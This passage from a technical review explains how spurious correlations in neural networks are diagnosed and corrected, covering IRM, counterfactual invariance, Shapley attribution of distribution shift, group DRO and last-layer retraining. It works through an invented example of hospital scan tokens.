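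The researchers did not apply the same reasoning to toxic online comments in the CivilComments dataset, where UNMASK confirmed ten patterns for both networks. Six involved words for religions, races or sexual orientations, which are plausible shortcuts because a comment is not toxic just for mentioning a group. But the pattern with the largest effect, a fall of 67 points for BERT, was insults such as "idiot". An insult is part of what makes a comment toxic, much as "superb" is part of what makes a review positive. The edits cannot establish that the insult pattern is spurious, because that is a claim about the task.

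The patterns were still useful for repair. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to divide the comments into groups and retrained BERT's last layer on balanced groups. Accuracy on the combination of label and identity where the model did worst rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work that needed people to label the groups had reached 70.1%, and the same repair with groups based on single words reached at most 68.2%. Most of the benefit came from proposing good patterns, since using all ten without the final causal check still gave 70.7%, which differs from 71.8% by well within the variation between training runs.

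### Dividing a drop in performance

Sometimes a network has become less accurate since last year or does worse at a new hospital, and the engineer has no particular failing input to examine. The cause is then a change in the process that produces the data, and that process may have changed in several ways at once.

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, start from a causal graph of that process. The graph splits the joint distribution into one mechanism per variable, which gives the variable's distribution for each setting of its direct causes (its "parents"):

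P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πⱼ P(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ)

The method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and measures the change after each replacement. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a network's performance.

Take the network that reads only the token, at the two invented hospitals. Last year, 97% of hospital A's patients had pneumonia, compared with 3% at hospital B, and technicians placed tokens on 98% of scans at A and 2% at B. Suppose that this year the pneumonia rates are 80% and 20%, and the token rates are 70% and 30%. Two mechanisms have changed, P(disease | hospital) and P(token | hospital). The network's accuracy is then:

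| | Old token practice | New token practice |
|---|---|---|
| Old admissions | 95% | 68.75% |
| New admissions | 78.8% | 62% |

Accuracy has dropped by 33 points. If admissions change first, they account for 16.2 points and the token practice for the remaining 16.8. If the token practice changes first, it accounts for 26.25 points and admissions for 6.75. Both papers remove this dependence on order by taking the Shapley value, which averages each change's contribution over all orders. Admissions then account for (16.2 + 6.75) / 2 ≈ 11.5 points and the token practice for (16.8 + 26.25) / 2 ≈ 21.5, which add up to 33.

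The accuracy an engineer would regain by reversing one change can differ from that change's share of the drop. Restoring the old token practice would raise accuracy from 62% to 78.8%, a gain of 16.8 points, although its share is 21.5. The gap can be larger. If half the patients at each hospital had pneumonia and technicians placed tokens at random, either change alone would reduce accuracy to 50%. Each change's share would be half of the 45-point drop, but reversing only one would not raise accuracy.

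Nobody has observed a year in which only the token practice changed, so its effect has to be estimated. Zhang and colleagues estimate such effects by giving more weight to old cases that would be more common under the new practice. At hospital A, the share of scans without a token rises from 2% to 30%, so each of the 32 old scans without one counts 15 times. The estimate becomes unreliable when it depends on so few cases, and it is impossible if the new practice produces cases of a kind that never occurred before.

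The method also depends on the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues describe a linear model that predicts y from x in two worlds. In one, x causes y and the average of x shifts. In the other, y causes x and the average of y shifts. The model's error can rise by exactly the same amount in both, but the mechanism to blame is different, so the drop in performance cannot reveal which world is the real one. They assume that the graph is known and that every variable in it has been measured. (Whether data can reveal the graph is a question for later.)

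Zhang and colleagues' version of the method takes account of what the network uses, unlike Budhathoki and colleagues' original. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label better than their shape did. When they changed the link between colour and label, the method attributed an ordinarily trained network's whole drop in accuracy to that link. A network trained to do well on every group lost little accuracy, and the method attributed almost no loss to the link. When the researchers replaced the mechanisms with the overall distribution of each variable, the results were meaningless, because the overall share of each colour had not changed.

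In a more realistic test, they trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care in the Midwestern United States and applied it to hospitals in the South. The model used decision trees rather than a neural network, but the method does not depend on the type of model. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in error to patients' ages, a cause the researchers had planted by removing older patients from the Midwestern data. Putting more of them back reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6% and worked better than retraining on the 250 available Southern patients, with or without the original data.

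The causes identified for failures on images are much less specific. Zhang and colleagues treated each image of a tumour slide from five hospitals as a single variable, and found that most of the loss of accuracy between hospitals came from differences in the images, not in how pathologists labelled them. This helps an engineer decide what kind of data to collect, but it doesn't identify the stain, scanner or marker responsible. The method could trace a failure to a token only if someone had recorded which scans had one.

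The mechanisms can also include the software that prepares the data. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of a failed processing job that fills a feature with empty values. The patients are the same, but the step that turns their raw records into inputs has changed.

### One failure of a learned controller

Averages do little to explain a single failure by a robot or vehicle whose learned controller has made hundreds of decisions. In *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu and colleagues (2023) search for a set of controller behaviours that was an actual cause of the failure, as Halpern and Pearl define the term. The variables in their analysis are the controller's input-output behaviours, meaning how it responds to particular readings.

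Suppose a car brakes gently 30 metres from a barrier, brakes gently again at 10 metres, and hits it. If braking hard at 10 metres would have prevented the collision, the second gentle braking is an actual cause. To establish this, the search has to find a response that avoids the collision, and that response can be used as the repair. Lu and colleagues prove that the system is repaired whenever the search finds a cause. If it finds none, the controller was very probably not responsible. They demonstrated the method on a standard simulated control task.

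The diagnosis identifies a bad response but not the training data or the feature of the readings that led to it. Actual causality also concerns a single occasion, so an engineer would still have to check that the new response does no harm on other occasions.

### Features nobody suspects

Engineers often look for shortcuts with explanation methods, which are meant to show what an answer was based on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues argue in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) that these methods may reveal a shortcut only to someone who already knows what to look for.

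Researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. To test whether a network relied on the added feature, they inserted it into images that the network had put in other classes. In the networks they used as examples of reliance, this changed the prediction to the class that had the feature in training more than 85% of the time. They also trained networks that hardly responded to any of the three features.

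One study tested three kinds of explanation: heat maps of the important pixels, scores for how much a network uses a concept that the user names, and lists of the training examples that most influenced an answer. When the researchers knew which feature to look for, heat maps and concept scores could reveal a network's use of a tag or stripes but were less effective for blur. Heat maps also highlighted the feature in networks that didn't use it. When the researchers looked only at ordinary images, as an engineer unaware of the feature would, none of the methods reliably distinguished networks that used the feature from those that didn't.

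A study with 200 people gave similar results. Participants saw a dog classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use. No explanation method helped participants who had not been warned about the added features. Among those who had been warned, only concept scores helped, and only for visible features. But someone who already suspects an added feature, such as a tag, can add or erase it and see whether the answer changes, without any explanation method.

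Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations often contain information about a network's shortcuts that people cannot see. For each shortcut they planted, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their explanations. The classifier was right between 71% and 89% of the time on networks it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. However, an engineer who does not already know the shortcut cannot train such a classifier, because the training examples must include networks with that shortcut planted in them.

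Py-holmes avoids part of the objection because it starts from a wrong answer and doesn't require the user to suspect a particular feature. The token-reading network is wrong only when the token and the diagnosis disagree, so its failures contain evidence that it relies on the token. But Py-holmes outputs a set of changed pixels, and a person still has to recognise a token in them. Adebayo and colleagues' results give little reason to expect people to do this well.

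UNMASK goes further by generating the suspected features itself and describing them in words. Its results on MNLI are weak evidence that it can find unknown shortcuts, because researchers had described the effects of shared words and negation years before, and GPT-4o's training data probably included those descriptions. UNMASK also missed two of the eight identities annotated in CivilComments, male and female. It can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes topic and style, probably the closest equivalents in text to a blurred background.

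UNMASK produced a more promising result on RewardBench2, a collection of answers to prompts in which some answers are marked as better than others. In one part of the collection, it found that answers naming a Harry Potter house were more likely to be marked as better, with an odds ratio of 3.6, a pattern people would be unlikely to suspect in advance. But Ravuru and Srivastava had no network to test there, so they showed only that the correlation exists in the data. Planting an equally odd pattern in a training set, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their tags, would test whether UNMASK can also detect when a network uses such a pattern.

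## When can data show that a correlation is spurious?

Counts of how often tokens and pneumonia occur together cannot show whether the link will hold at the next hospital, because different causal structures can produce identical counts. Take the 3,200 invented scans again, but suppose nobody recorded which hospital each one came from:

| | Pneumonia | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 1,520 | 80 |
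| No token | 80 | 1,520 |

A causal graph draws an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. At least two such graphs fit this table. In the first, the hospital influences both the token and the disease, as before. In the second, the disease leads to the token because a nurse at each hospital examines patients before the scan and marks those who seem to have pneumonia. The nurse marks 95% of patients who have it and 5% of those who don't. Adding the lung shadow to the table would not distinguish the two graphs. The shadow depends only on the disease in both, so each combination of token, shadow and diagnosis is as common under one graph as under the other.

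The two graphs give different predictions for a new hospital. If technicians' habits explain the tokens, the token-reading network's accuracy will fall to 50% at a hospital that puts tokens on half its scans at random. If nurses' examinations explain the tokens, and nurses at the new hospital work the same way, accuracy will stay at 95% whatever share of the patients has pneumonia. A million more scans of the same kind would only make the estimates of the same four proportions more precise.

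*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe fairly well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. All three causal graphs can produce exactly the same data, and people reject the first because of what they know about human reproduction.

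A single dataset can sometimes reveal the direction of an effect, but only with extra assumptions. For example, suppose that Y = f(X) + noise, where the noise is independent of X. Then a model of the same form usually won't fit in the reverse direction, although it will if f is linear and X and the noise are both Gaussian (follow a bell curve). If the assumption about the noise is wrong, the inferred direction may be wrong too.

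### What else an engineer can use

Data from separate environments, here hospitals, can rule out a graph that fits the pooled data perfectly. At hospital A, 96.9% of patients have pneumonia whether or not they have a token. If the nurses' marks explained the tokens, the figure would be 99.8% for patients with a token and 62% for those without.

Schölkopf and colleagues explain why this works using weather stations. Altitude affects temperature, and although Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of altitudes, the expected temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both. The expected altitude at a given temperature lacks this stability. They argue that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few causal mechanisms, so relations that stay fixed while others change may be causal.

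The right intervention can also show which graph is correct. One option is to swap the two hospitals' technicians for a week. If the technicians' habit explains the tokens, the tokens will move to the hospital with the healthy patients, and the token-reading network's accuracy will drop from 95% to 5%. If the nurses' marks explain the tokens, their location and the network's accuracy will stay the same. Putting tokens on randomly chosen patients would not help, because the pneumonia rate would stay the same under both graphs.

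Both approaches require someone to have labelled which scans show a token. These labels also make several correction methods possible, but they don't establish that the token is spurious. Expert knowledge might be the easiest way to find that out, because a technician could explain in one sentence why the tokens are there.

### Does the label cause the features?

Suppose that someone has labelled the tokens and decided that they should not affect the answer. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this requirement a definition. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. They call f counterfactually invariant to Z when switching Z from one value to another never changes the prediction:

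f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Ordinary data contain only one version of each scan, so nobody can check this definition on them directly. Veitch and colleagues prove, however, that a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy a condition that ordinary data can test. Which condition applies depends on the causal graph:

- If the label causes the features, f(X) must be independent of Z among inputs with the same label.
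- If the features cause the label, and Z and the label are linked by a common cause, f(X) must be independent of Z overall.

The first condition applies to chest scans labelled by a laboratory test, because the disease causes the shadow. The network that uses only the lungs predicts pneumonia for 86% of the scans with a token and 14% of those without. Its predictions are strongly correlated with the token overall, but only because patients with tokens are usually ill. Among patients with pneumonia, it predicts pneumonia 90% of the time with or without a token, as the first condition requires.

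For the second condition, Veitch and colleagues use product reviews, where the text influences how many readers vote a review helpful, and Z is how positive the review sounds. Suppose that informative reviews get more votes, and that people who buy books vote generously and write cheerful reviews. If informativeness and cheerfulness are unrelated, a predictor that uses only informativeness will give similar predictions for cheerful and gloomy reviews overall. But among reviews voted helpful, the uninformative ones mostly got their votes from generous book buyers, so they tend to be cheerful. Requiring predictions to be independent of Z within each label would therefore wrongly penalise this predictor.

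The causal direction between the features and the label doesn't always determine which condition applies. Even when the features cause the label, the condition within each label can apply if the link to Z comes from how people selected the data.

Enforcing the wrong condition on the invented scans would severely reduce accuracy. The condition requires a network's answers to be independent of the tokens overall. A network that ignores tokens could meet it only by ignoring the lungs too, which would leave it no better than chance. The most accurate rule that meets the condition is right about 54% of the time, and it has to read the token so that it can answer "pneumonia" less readily when one is present.

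Veitch and colleagues found a similar effect in real text. They trained BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one task, BERT had to predict from a review whether the product was tagged as clothing, a label that influences the text. They then swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The penalty for the right condition made the predictions less sensitive to the swaps, while the other penalty made them more sensitive. In another test, they made a nonsense suffix on common words correlate with the review's score. With the right penalty, adding or removing the suffix changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels. With the wrong penalty, it changed at least 2.8%, and reaching that figure took a penalty strong enough to harm accuracy.

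The two conditions are also well-known definitions of fairness when Z is a feature such as gender. Independence overall is called demographic parity, and CARE's final check on the gap between men and women measures it. Independence within each label is called equalised odds. The two are generally incompatible, so an engineer who wants predictions that would be the same for a person of another gender needs a causal graph to choose between them.

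A model can satisfy the right condition without being counterfactually invariant, because the condition concerns averages over groups, in which individual changes can cancel out. Veitch and colleagues also assume that the part of the input unaffected by Z is statistically independent of Z, apart from any link through the label. If that part and Z share another cause, the penalty removes more information than necessary.

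Even the causal direction between input and label can be disputed. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) ends with a dialogue between two fictional students. One argues that pixels cause the labels in most image classification, because people look at an image and then label it. The other points out that this is not so when the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy. The same scans might therefore need a different condition depending on whether the labels came from a radiologist reading them or from a biopsy.

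### Looking for what stays the same

Veitch and colleagues' method needs labels for the token but only one environment. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which needs data from several environments instead of those labels. If the environments are hospitals, for example, an engineer only has to know which hospital each scan came from.

IRM divides a network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. It looks for features for which one classifier is the best possible in every environment:

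- minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,
- subject to w being the best classifier for Φ in each training environment e.

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying w to the output of Φ. For the usual loss functions, the constraint requires the average label for a given value of the features to be the same in every environment where that value occurs. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs have green backgrounds and 90% do in another's, a classifier that relies on the background can't be the best in both.

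This problem is hard to solve exactly, because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1. It fixes w at 1 and minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ].

If scaling all the outputs up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty is positive. The constant λ controls how much the penalty matters compared with ordinary accuracy.

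Their best-known experiment uses handwritten digits. The label is 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, but the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, so no rule based on shape can be more than 75% accurate. They coloured each digit red or green, and the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
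|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training produced a network that relied mainly on colour and did much worse than random guessing when the link between colour and label reversed. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) produced a network whose accuracy was within about 6 percentage points of that of a network trained without colour.

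Each label is equally common in every environment of the digits example, but pneumonia is much rarer at hospital B than at hospital A. As a result, a patient whose scan has a lung shadow has pneumonia 99.6% of the time at hospital A but 22.5% of the time at hospital B. The shadow therefore fails IRM's criterion, as the token does. An engineer could include equal numbers of sick and healthy patients from each hospital, but then the token would no longer predict the disease in the pooled data, and ordinary training would not favor it.

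The constraint also has a loophole, because it compares environments only at feature values that occur in both. Features that identify the hospital never take the same value in two hospitals, so a network can satisfy the constraint by recognising the hospital and applying that hospital's pneumonia rate. This is a serious possibility with real X-rays, given how easily Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell hospitals apart.

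### How many environments?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features have the same link to the label in every environment, while others ("varying features") have a link that changes between environments. It assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the method itself. When the input is a linear mixture of these features, the paper proves that invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the best invariant predictor if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, IRM's best solution relies on varying features.

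For example, suppose two features vary between hospitals, the token and the brightness of the image. On some scale, pneumonia shifts the token by 3 and the brightness by 1 at hospital A, and by 1 and 3 at hospital B. Their sum shifts by 4 at both hospitals, so it looks invariant. It might not shift by 4 at a third hospital, and data from there would normally reveal the coincidence. But if images differ between hospitals in 20 ways, an engineer needs 21 hospitals. The guarantee in Arjovsky and colleagues' paper is stricter, requiring about 100 environments when inputs have 100 dimensions and the representation keeps 10 of them.

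That guarantee also covers only linear models, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out, and deep networks are nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear predictor that ignores the varying features on inputs like those in training and uses them everywhere else. It looks almost perfect by IRMv1's standard because its dependence on them shows in only a tiny fraction of the training data. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinarily trained network, and if the varying links reverse there, it can be wrong almost every time. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a predictor, but it does show that a low penalty doesn't guarantee good behaviour at a very different hospital.

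Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical form of IRM can do worse than ordinary training even in a simplified version of the coloured digits with just two inputs, shape and colour. In their example, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, while colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The exact form of IRM uses shape alone and has a test loss of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical form in the limit of very large λ.

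The practical form does worse because it checks only whether scaling the outputs would help. A predictor whose output takes its sign from the shape, with magnitude 0.96 when shape and colour agree and 0.29 when they disagree, passes this check in both training environments even though it uses colour. Adding environments in which colour disagrees less than 28% of the time makes no difference. All three predictors still choose labels by shape and differ only in their confidence, so the damage is milder than it appears from the losses.

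The practical constraint is also sensitive to small errors in the data. When Kamath and colleagues changed the proportions in three training environments by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might, no useful predictor satisfied the constraint exactly any more. A moderate λ tolerates such errors, but there is no established way to choose it.

### Is it better than ordinary training?

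*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), by two of IRM's four creators, compares IRM with ordinary training and seven other methods. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, each time holding out one environment for testing. They paid particular attention to how researchers choose settings such as λ, because an engineer normally has no data from the environment where the network will be used.

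| Data used to choose settings | Coloured digits: ordinary | Coloured digits: IRM | All seven datasets: ordinary | All seven datasets: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage on the coloured digits only when the researchers used the test environment to choose the settings. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues had also chosen their settings this way, so the 66.9% in the original experiment overstates what an engineer could expect in practice.

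The averages over seven datasets are weaker evidence against IRM. In six of the datasets, the environments differ in how the images look, as photographs differ from cartoons, but probably not in how appearance relates to the label. IRM was designed for cases where that relation changes, so these datasets hardly test it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that every method of this kind assumes some form of invariance that nobody can test in advance.

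*Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends the approach to learning without labels, and Delzer and Bender list variants of IRM published as recently as 2025. They report that independent comparisons have had mixed results, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating the specialised methods. They had the same difficulty with settings in their own experiments, which did not include IRM. When a spurious correlation is very strong, the validation data contain too few exceptions to show reliably which network is best.

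### Pixels are not causal variables

So far, the causal graphs have had variables such as "token" and "disease". A scan arrives as thousands of pixels, and causation happens between the things in the picture, not between its pixels. Causal representation learning tries to recover those things from the data. Schölkopf and colleagues write the problem as

X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ),

where X is the image, the S's are unknown causal variables and G is an unknown function that turns them into pixels. One design uses an encoder to compress the image into a few numbers, passes them through an SCM and uses a decoder to rebuild the image. Training rewards accurate rebuilding.

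Accurate rebuilding is not enough to find the right variables. Suppose that the brightness of the token, a, and the density of the lungs, b, are independent and follow the same bell curve. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve. A decoder can rebuild every image equally well from either pair, so the images cannot show which pair is real. Schölkopf and colleagues note that there are infinitely many equivalent solutions when all the data come from one unchanging distribution. (Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps, which can find any algorithm in a network, exploit a similar freedom.)

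An identifiability result is a theorem that states assumptions under which every model that fits the data must recover the same variables, usually apart from harmless differences such as their order or scale. These assumptions have to supply information that a single distribution lacks, such as interventions on separate variables, several views of the same object, or environments in which only a few mechanisms change.

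In the example, two scans that differ only in the token's brightness would be enough to tell the pairs apart, because only a changes in the first pair, while both numbers change in the second. Schölkopf and colleagues cite a proof that sparse changes of this kind suffice in theory, given suitable training data. But the changes that occur in the data limit which variables a method can separate. If the token and the image's contrast always change together, the data gives a method no way to separate them.

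Scanning the same patients at both hospitals on the same day would provide useful pairs, even if nobody suspected the token beforehand. The pairs would isolate all the differences between the hospitals' images as a group, which may be all an engineer needs. Schölkopf and colleagues accept that recovering every causal variable may often be unrealistic, and that the right level of detail depends on the task.

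### Spurious for what purpose?

Even a complete and correct causal graph would not show which correlations are spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if people don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word because others now apply it to any feature that correlates with the label without causing it, which would make even the lung shadow spurious.

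Arjovsky and colleagues' formal theory has much the same consequence. It allows a new environment to alter any mechanism except the one that produces the label, so only predictors that use the label's direct causes are safe in every environment. A chest scan mostly shows effects of pneumonia rather than its causes, and one can always imagine a change, such as a faulty detector, that would break the link between those effects and the disease, so somebody has to decide which changes are realistic enough to guard against.

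Veitch and colleagues describe the choice as a judgement that depends on the problem. In their example, an enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, and the detail makes the review more helpful. A predictor that is counterfactually invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail, even if using it would improve predictions everywhere. Whether it makes sense to give up that improvement depends on why the site's owners wanted enthusiasm not to matter.

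The same is true of the token. It doesn't help a doctor at hospital A tell which of today's patients have pneumonia, because patients there are equally likely to be ill with or without a token. But a health authority estimating the number of cases in an unsorted archive from the two hospitals could learn a great deal from the tokens, and would be right to use them.

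## How is reliance on a spurious feature removed?

Once people have decided that a feature should not influence a network's answers, engineers can change the training data, the training objective, the last layer, the activations or weights in earlier layers, or the calculation that turns the network's outputs into an answer.

The invented scans show what has to change. Suppose that a network's earlier layers detect both the token and the lung shadow, and that its last layer adds up the evidence. Let T be 1 if a scan has a token and −1 if it doesn't, and let S be the same for the shadow. Fitting the last layer to the 3,200 scans by logistic regression gives

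log-odds of pneumonia = 2.94T + 2.20S

The weights are ln(0.95/0.05) for the token and ln(0.9/0.1) for the shadow. The network outputs "pneumonia" when the total is positive, so the token, which has the larger weight, determines the output whenever the two features conflict. The token matches the diagnosis in two groups of 1,520 patients each and conflicts with it in two groups of 80 each. The network classifies everyone in the larger groups correctly and everyone in the smaller groups incorrectly. Its average accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the group where it is lowest) is zero.

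### Changing the data

Training examples that break the usual link between a spurious feature and the label can reduce a network's reliance on that feature. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to create such examples by reversing the sentiment of film reviews, changing nothing else unless they had to. For example, a negative review of a horror film became an enthusiastic review of the same film. The equivalent for the scans would be to change the lungs and the diagnosis but keep the token, so that each token appears with both diagnoses.

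A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews correctly classified 80.0% of original test reviews but only 51.0% of rewritten ones, which is no better than guessing. It had learned that "romantic" signals a good review and "horror" a bad one. Adding rewritten reviews to the training set raised accuracy to 83.7% on the original test reviews and 87.3% on the rewritten ones. Training on the same total number of original reviews gave only 54.3% on the rewritten ones, so the larger training set does not explain the improvement.

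The rewritten test reviews came from the same exercise as the rewritten training reviews, so results on other kinds of text are better evidence. The benefit was smaller on those texts. BERT gained 3.6 to 5.1 percentage points on Amazon reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews, compared with training on an equal number of original reviews. Each rewrite took a worker about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

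*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) uses a linear model to explain that original examples are not enough because core and spurious features play much the same role in generating them. The causal reasoning behind the rewriting was informal. Kaushik and colleagues say they take inspiration from causality without using its mathematics. Their follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), acknowledges that the underlying causal model had remained unclear.

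Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) works the other way round, by altering the spurious feature and keeping the label. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use an image generator to find out what the network relies on, so nobody has to suspect the token in advance:

1. Take a training image and have the generator make a small, realistic change that switches the network to the other answer.
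2. Show both images to a teacher, who decides whether the altered image really belongs to the other class.
3. If it doesn't, add the altered image to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the network on the enlarged data.
5. Measure feedback accuracy, the share of altered validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. Repeat the process, and keep the network from the round with the highest feedback accuracy.

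When a scan has both a token and a shadow, erasing the token is enough to make the network predict "healthy", but a radiologist still sees pneumonia. The altered scan is therefore added to the group of scans with pneumonia but no token. If all 1,520 scans with both features produced such an altered scan, that group would grow from 80 to 1,600.

The paper's text and its algorithm are inconsistent about whether to also add the altered images that the teacher accepts. Delzer and Bender discard these images because most of them belong to groups that are already large.

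The generator is hard to design because imperceptible noise can also change a network's answer, and a teacher can't learn anything from such a change. Delzer and Bender explain that the generator follows a smoothed copy of the network, changes one feature at a time, and blocks features it has already changed so that further attempts reveal others. When Bender and colleagues substituted an older generator, CFKD made no improvement on two of three datasets.

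With 1,000 images per dataset and a strong correlation, CFKD raised average accuracy across the four groups from 55.3% to 78.7% on tissue slides from different hospitals, and from 51.1% to 94.5% on artificial images of squares whose brightness correlated with that of the background. It performed best of six correction methods on four of five datasets. On the squares and on faces marked with a copyright tag, it still worked when the training data contained no exceptions to the correlation.

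In most of these tests, the teacher was another network trained on data without the correlation. An engineer who had such a network could use it instead of repairing the flawed one. A human teacher also improved the network in a smaller test on the squares, while random verdicts reduced its accuracy to chance.

The fifth dataset came from a real problem, counting follicles at different stages of growth to test whether a chemical harms the ovaries of rats' offspring. Growing follicles have extra layers of cells, but they are also usually larger, and the network relied on size. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which describes an early version of the method, the researchers themselves judged three rounds of 100 altered images. Afterwards, the generator's changes seemed aimed at removing cells instead of just shrinking the follicle,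 though the researchers checked this only by eye. In the 2025 paper, accuracy averaged over the groups rose from 65.9% to 83.9%.

### Changing the objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so 160 exceptions among 3,200 scans count for little. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of the worst group:

min over θ of max over g of E[loss(θ; x, y) | group g]

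Here θ is the network's weights and g is a group. On the scans, a network that relies on the token classifies 0% of the worst group correctly, while one that relies on the lungs classifies 90% of every group correctly, so this objective favours the network that relies on the lungs.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give each group an importance q. After each example, the algorithm multiplies its group's q by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the q's so they add to 1. It then takes an ordinary training step scaled by that group's q. Groups with high losses gain influence as training continues.

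Group DRO made little difference at first, because large networks can memorise their training data. Once a network gets every training example right, every group's loss is near zero, so there is no worst group left to improve. On celebrity photographs, where few of the men are blond, worst-group accuracy on new images was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues then made the penalty on large weights 1,000 times stronger than usual, which prevented memorisation. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO and fell to 37.8% with ordinary training. Stopping the training early had a similar effect.

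Small groups still did worse on new images than in training. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, only 56 training images show a waterbird on land. Accuracy in that group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

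Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, so someone has to record which scans have tokens. The formula contains no causal model, so people make all the causal judgements when they choose the groups. Grouping the scans by shadow and diagnosis instead would make the same objective favour the token, which predicts the diagnosis correctly 95% of the time in each of those groups.

### Retraining only the last layer

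Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network may already represent the core feature well even when its predictions rely on the spurious one. They trained networks on versions of the Waterbirds dataset, then tested them on the usual images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

| Backgrounds that matched the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, usual images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
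|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any exceptions to the correlation could recognise the birds once the misleading background was gone. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have taught them about birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same without pretraining. They trained a network on images with a digit in the top half and an item of clothing in the bottom half, where the digit always matched the label. The network misclassified every image in the worst group, yet a simple classifier could still identify the clothing from the network's last-layer features. Such a classifier failed only when the correlation was perfect and the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to recognise.

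Deep feature reweighting (DFR) replaces only the last layer. An engineer trains the network as usual, builds a small dataset with equal numbers of images from each group, and fits a new last layer to it by logistic regression. Images that the network has not trained on work best. To use more of the data, Kirichenko and colleagues average the last-layer weights fitted to ten random balanced subsets.

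For the invented scans, balancing leaves 80 from each group:

| | Original scans | Balanced scans |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, token | 1,520 | 80 |
| Pneumonia, no token | 80 | 80 |
| Healthy, token | 80 | 80 |
| Healthy, no token | 1,520 | 80 |
| **Resulting weight of token** | 2.94 | 0 |
| **Resulting weight of shadow** | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| **Average accuracy at hospitals A and B** | 95% | 90% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | 0% | 90% |

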